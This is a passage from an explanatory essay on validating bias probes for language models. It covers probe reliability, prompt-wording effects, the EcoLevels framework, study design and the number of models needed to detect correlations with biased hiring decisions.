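Noise may explain part of the IAT's weak correlations with behavior. It is a poor explanation for weak correlations from a model probe, because researchers can easily run the probe many times and average the results. If a single run has a reliability of 0.50, like the IAT, the average of 100 runs has a reliability of 0.99, and noise in the probe then lowers its correlation with behavior by less than 1 percent.

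Models also differ in stable ways that a probe could measure. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in each of two languages, and the answers were consistent enough to identify the model. *Machine individuality* (2026) divided models' ratings of words into four parts: what all models share, each model's tendency to rate high or low, its particular reactions to particular words, and noise. The particular reactions formed a consistent pattern for each model. Only the parts that differ between models can help rank them, because a stereotype that every model shares equally raises all their scores without distinguishing them.

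A very reliable score can still fail to predict behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models 300 questions about their own behavior, 30 times each. Scores from different runs correlated with each other at 0.965 or more, but with people's ratings of how the models behaved at only 0.09 on average. The ratings were noisier than the questionnaire, but even after correcting for measurement error in both, the correlations for four of the five traits were weak, from −0.18 to 0.26. The fifth trait, verbosity, correlated at 0.40 before correction, though with a wide confidence interval. The study tested self-report rather than an implicit probe, but a reliable probe could fail in the same way.

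Repetition also cannot remove the effects of wording. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, asked 12 models the same questions about gender stereotypes in nine formats, which differed only in the instructions and in whether the answer options had capital or lower-case letters. On questions without enough information for an answer, the correlation between models' bias scores in two formats ranged from −0.18 to 0.77. These were small, early models, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised the lowest correlation to 0.33. But Jung and colleagues found a similar problem in somewhat newer models. When they reversed the order of the answer options on a sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers.

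The remedy is to use many wordings. Suppose the variance in single scores comes equally from real differences between models, from wordings that affect models differently, and from random noise. Then:

reliability = 1 / (1 + 1/number of wordings + 1/total number of runs)

Running one wording a thousand times gives a reliability of 0.50, while dividing the thousand runs evenly among ten wordings gives 0.91.

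Rewording a probe's sentences does not remove every error. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues found in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024) that models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than when they mentioned other groups. They suggest that writers rarely mention that someone is White, so a phrase like "a White cartoonist" is unusual in the training text. Rewording would not help if every version states the race, so a probe should identify groups in several ways, including by people's names.

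Validation also has to be repeated, because developers update their models. As Lin notes, evidence that a test is reliable on one version may not apply to the next.

### Small biases in widely used models

The argument that small effects add up is stronger for models than for people. If employers used a model that approved women 1 percentage point less often than equally qualified men, 10 million applications from women would result in 100,000 fewer approvals. Human managers differ in their biases, so a woman rejected by one might do better with the next, but she may face the same bias again if both employers use the same model.

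This argument requires a real gap that consistently favors the same group. If a model favors men with half of the prompts that employers use and women with the other half, the total effect could be close to zero, although individual applicants might still be treated unfairly. Researchers need to check for such reversals, because some models in the study of clinic queues changed which group they favored depending on the medical service.

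A large number of decisions also makes a gap more harmful without making a probe any better at predicting it.

### Matching the probe to the question

In their 2025 paper, Morehouse and colleagues propose a framework called EcoLevels for choosing probes and predicting when their results will carry over to real use. It has two dimensions. The first is *ecological validity*, or how closely a probe resembles the task the researcher cares about. WinoBias, for example, has high ecological validity for a question about how models interpret pronouns, but not for a question about hiring. The second is the level of abstraction:

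- *Associations* are links between ideas that do not depend on a particular task, such as pairing names with occupations.
- *Task-dependent decisions* have a clear task in an artificial setting, such as guessing which of two students is bad at math.
- *Naturalistic output* imitates real use, such as writing a reference letter or scoring a résumé.

The company in the opening example found strong bias when models paired names with occupations, but none when a model scored résumés. Both results can be correct, because under EcoLevels they address different questions. The first is whether models link occupations with gender. To test this, Morehouse and colleagues narrow a list of 24 probes to two association tests, including Bai and colleagues' Word Association Test. The second is whether models can put some job candidates at a disadvantage, which they test with realistic tasks involving interview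 answers, cover letters and résumés. Morehouse and colleagues suggest that the way developers train models may explain why the results differ.

The framework leads to four predictions:

- Within a model, probes of similar biases should agree better within a level than between levels.
- Associations should match real workforce statistics more closely than the other levels do.
- Results should vary most between models where developers' training has the most influence.
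- Bias should be weaker for prominent groups and high-stakes areas, such as women in hiring.

The evidence for these predictions is mixed. Hiring audits have mostly found small gaps, as the last prediction implies, but that prediction does not explain why many of the gaps favor women or Black applicants. Lum and colleagues' three writing tasks all elicit naturalistic output, yet the tasks' rankings of models agreed no better with each other than with the ranking from a simple association test. That comparison was between models, however, and the first prediction is about probes within one model.

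Katô and Miyao treated WinoBias as the behavior to predict, but EcoLevels classifies it as an association test. Under that classification, the high correlations they found would show that measures at the same level agree, not that associations predict realistic decisions.

Morehouse and colleagues acknowledge that the levels shade into one another. Nor does the framework estimate how strongly results at one level predict those at another, so researchers still have to measure that. The paper's five lessons from the social sciences are useful for planning such a study:

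1. Define what the probe should measure. Researchers often test associations between gender and occupations, then draw conclusions about gender bias in general.
2. Translate human concepts, such as implicit bias, instead of borrowing them unchanged.
3. Use conflicting results to work out when a bias appears and when it doesn't.
4. Design experiments that will be interesting whatever they find, which reduces the temptation to publish only the probes that worked.
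5. Ask narrow questions. Whether Gemini's associations match the American workforce is a more useful question than whether Gemini is biased, and other researchers can find the answer more easily.

### What the study should include

Contreras's study is a good template because it was preregistered, used a fresh conversation for each question, and measured behavior separately. A study of an implicit probe and hiring could follow the same plan.

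Researchers should first publish a plan that states the probe's wordings, the decisions they will measure, how they will treat refusals, and which correlation is the main result. Lin warns that data from language models are so easy to collect that a team can try many versions and report the one that worked. The plan should also say when data collection will stop, for example when each model's average reaches a chosen precision.

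Researchers should run the probe and the decision tasks in separate conversations, so that the probe's word pairs can't influence the decisions. The tasks should use real job postings and full résumés, and should include several kinds of decision, such as screening applicants, suggesting salaries and writing references, because a model's bias in one may not predict its bias in another.

Screening decisions are easy to count, but someone has to judge the references, and other language models should not be the only judges. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was only just statistically significant, but researchers using only AI judges might have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

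The researchers would use some models to choose the word lists and scoring, then test the probe on others. Holding out all the models from certain developers is safer than picking test models at random, because models from one developer often share training data and methods.

Validation should also compare the probe with other predictors of behavior, such as an explicit benchmark, which may be easy to beat. Jung and colleagues compared models' answers to standard questionnaires on sexism and racism with their reference letters and housing recommendations. The correlations were negative, so models that seemed less prejudiced on a questionnaire tended to show more bias in the corresponding task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but often emphasized women's warmth in reference letters. The comparison included only 16 models, so the correlations are imprecise.

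Lin cites a more encouraging result from Ma and colleagues, who adapted the IAT to measure how positively models respond to 5,000 neutral words. The scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models generated. Lin suggests such measures may suit language models better than self-report. But the general tone of a model's writing differs from its treatment of social groups, so the result is a reason to try a similar test on decisions about people.

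A short trial of the task itself would be harder for the probe to beat. Suppose models' true racial gaps in hiring have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and 7 percent of matched pairs of applicants get different answers, as with GPT-5.4-mini. A trial with 200 pairs would have a standard error of about 1.9 points (the square root of 0.07/200). That is too imprecise to judge a single model, but across models the trial's results would still correlate with the true gaps at about 0.63. With 2,000 pairs, the correlation would be about 0.93.

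In Kumar and colleagues' data, association and decision scores correlated at 0.59, but the decisions closely resembled the probe. A trial with 200 pairs takes 400 prompts, fewer than the 750 that Apsel and Jones used for each average association score, although prompts with résumés are longer.

### How many models?

The number of models needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of r is roughly:

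N = (2.80 / [½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))])² + 3

For an r of 0.25, the expression in square brackets is about 0.255, so N is about 123. The table's last column shows how often the lower-scoring of two models would also be the less biased one, assuming scores and biases follow bell curves.

| True correlation | Models needed | Lower-scoring model is less biased |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 782 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 123 | 58% |
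| 0.40 | 47 | 63% |
| 0.60 | 19 | 70% |

Andric's study had 24 models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in five, and would then overestimate it by at least 60 percent.

A company would gain little from a probe whose scores have a correlation of 0.25 with behavior, because the lower-scoring of two models would also behave with less bias only 58 percent of the time. A more useful correlation of 0.60 takes only about 19 models to detect. Small studies cannot rule out weak correlations, but they can provide evidence against correlations strong enough to help a company choose a model.

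These figures assume the models are independent, which they are not. Suppose each developer contributes five models, and scores for models from the same developer correlate at 0.5 on both the probe and the hiring gap. The design effect for a correlation between the two is then about 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2. The 123 models would provide about as much information as 62 independent ones, so the study would need about 246. Running more conversations with each model would not solve this.

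### Why not test every use directly?

Jung and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should replace abstract tests with behavioral ones close to real tasks. Morehouse and colleagues agree that direct testing is reasonable for a model with a narrow use, but they don't consider it sufficient for a general-purpose model. They add that realistic prompts tend to be longer and therefore expensive to run in large numbers.

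When the use is known, a direct test is better. If 7 percent of matched pairs get different decisions, a company needs about 5,500 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 1 percentage point (2.80² × 0.07 / 0.01²). It would need more if many pairs shared names or job postings. This is a modest amount of testing for a system that will screen thousands of applicants.

Nobody can test every use of a model, and a probe helps with an untested use only if its scores predict behavior there. Researchers can check this by holding out tasks as well as models. For example, they might develop a probe using hiring and lending decisions, then see whether it predicts bias in choosing tenants.

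A probe's predictions should be compared with estimates from direct tests of related uses. For example, a company could estimate a model's bias in choosing tenants from its bias in lending. Those estimates may be poor too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a model's racial gap barely predicted its gender gap on the same task once the oldest model was left out. A probe that predicted bias better than such estimates would be worth using.

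Companies can also reduce the number of untested uses. Morehouse and colleagues recommend consulting collections of real user conversations to identify common and consequential tasks. A company could test the most important ones directly, along with a random sample of the rest. If it tested 60 randomly chosen uses thoroughly and found no serious bias, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the remaining uses have serious bias.

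Such a sample would not show where the remaining problems are, and a probe might help find them. If an auditor uses a probe's score only to choose what to test next, the score can be less accurate than one a company uses to decide whether to adopt a model, because a direct test will follow. But the probe would still have to find problems faster than testing randomly chosen uses would.
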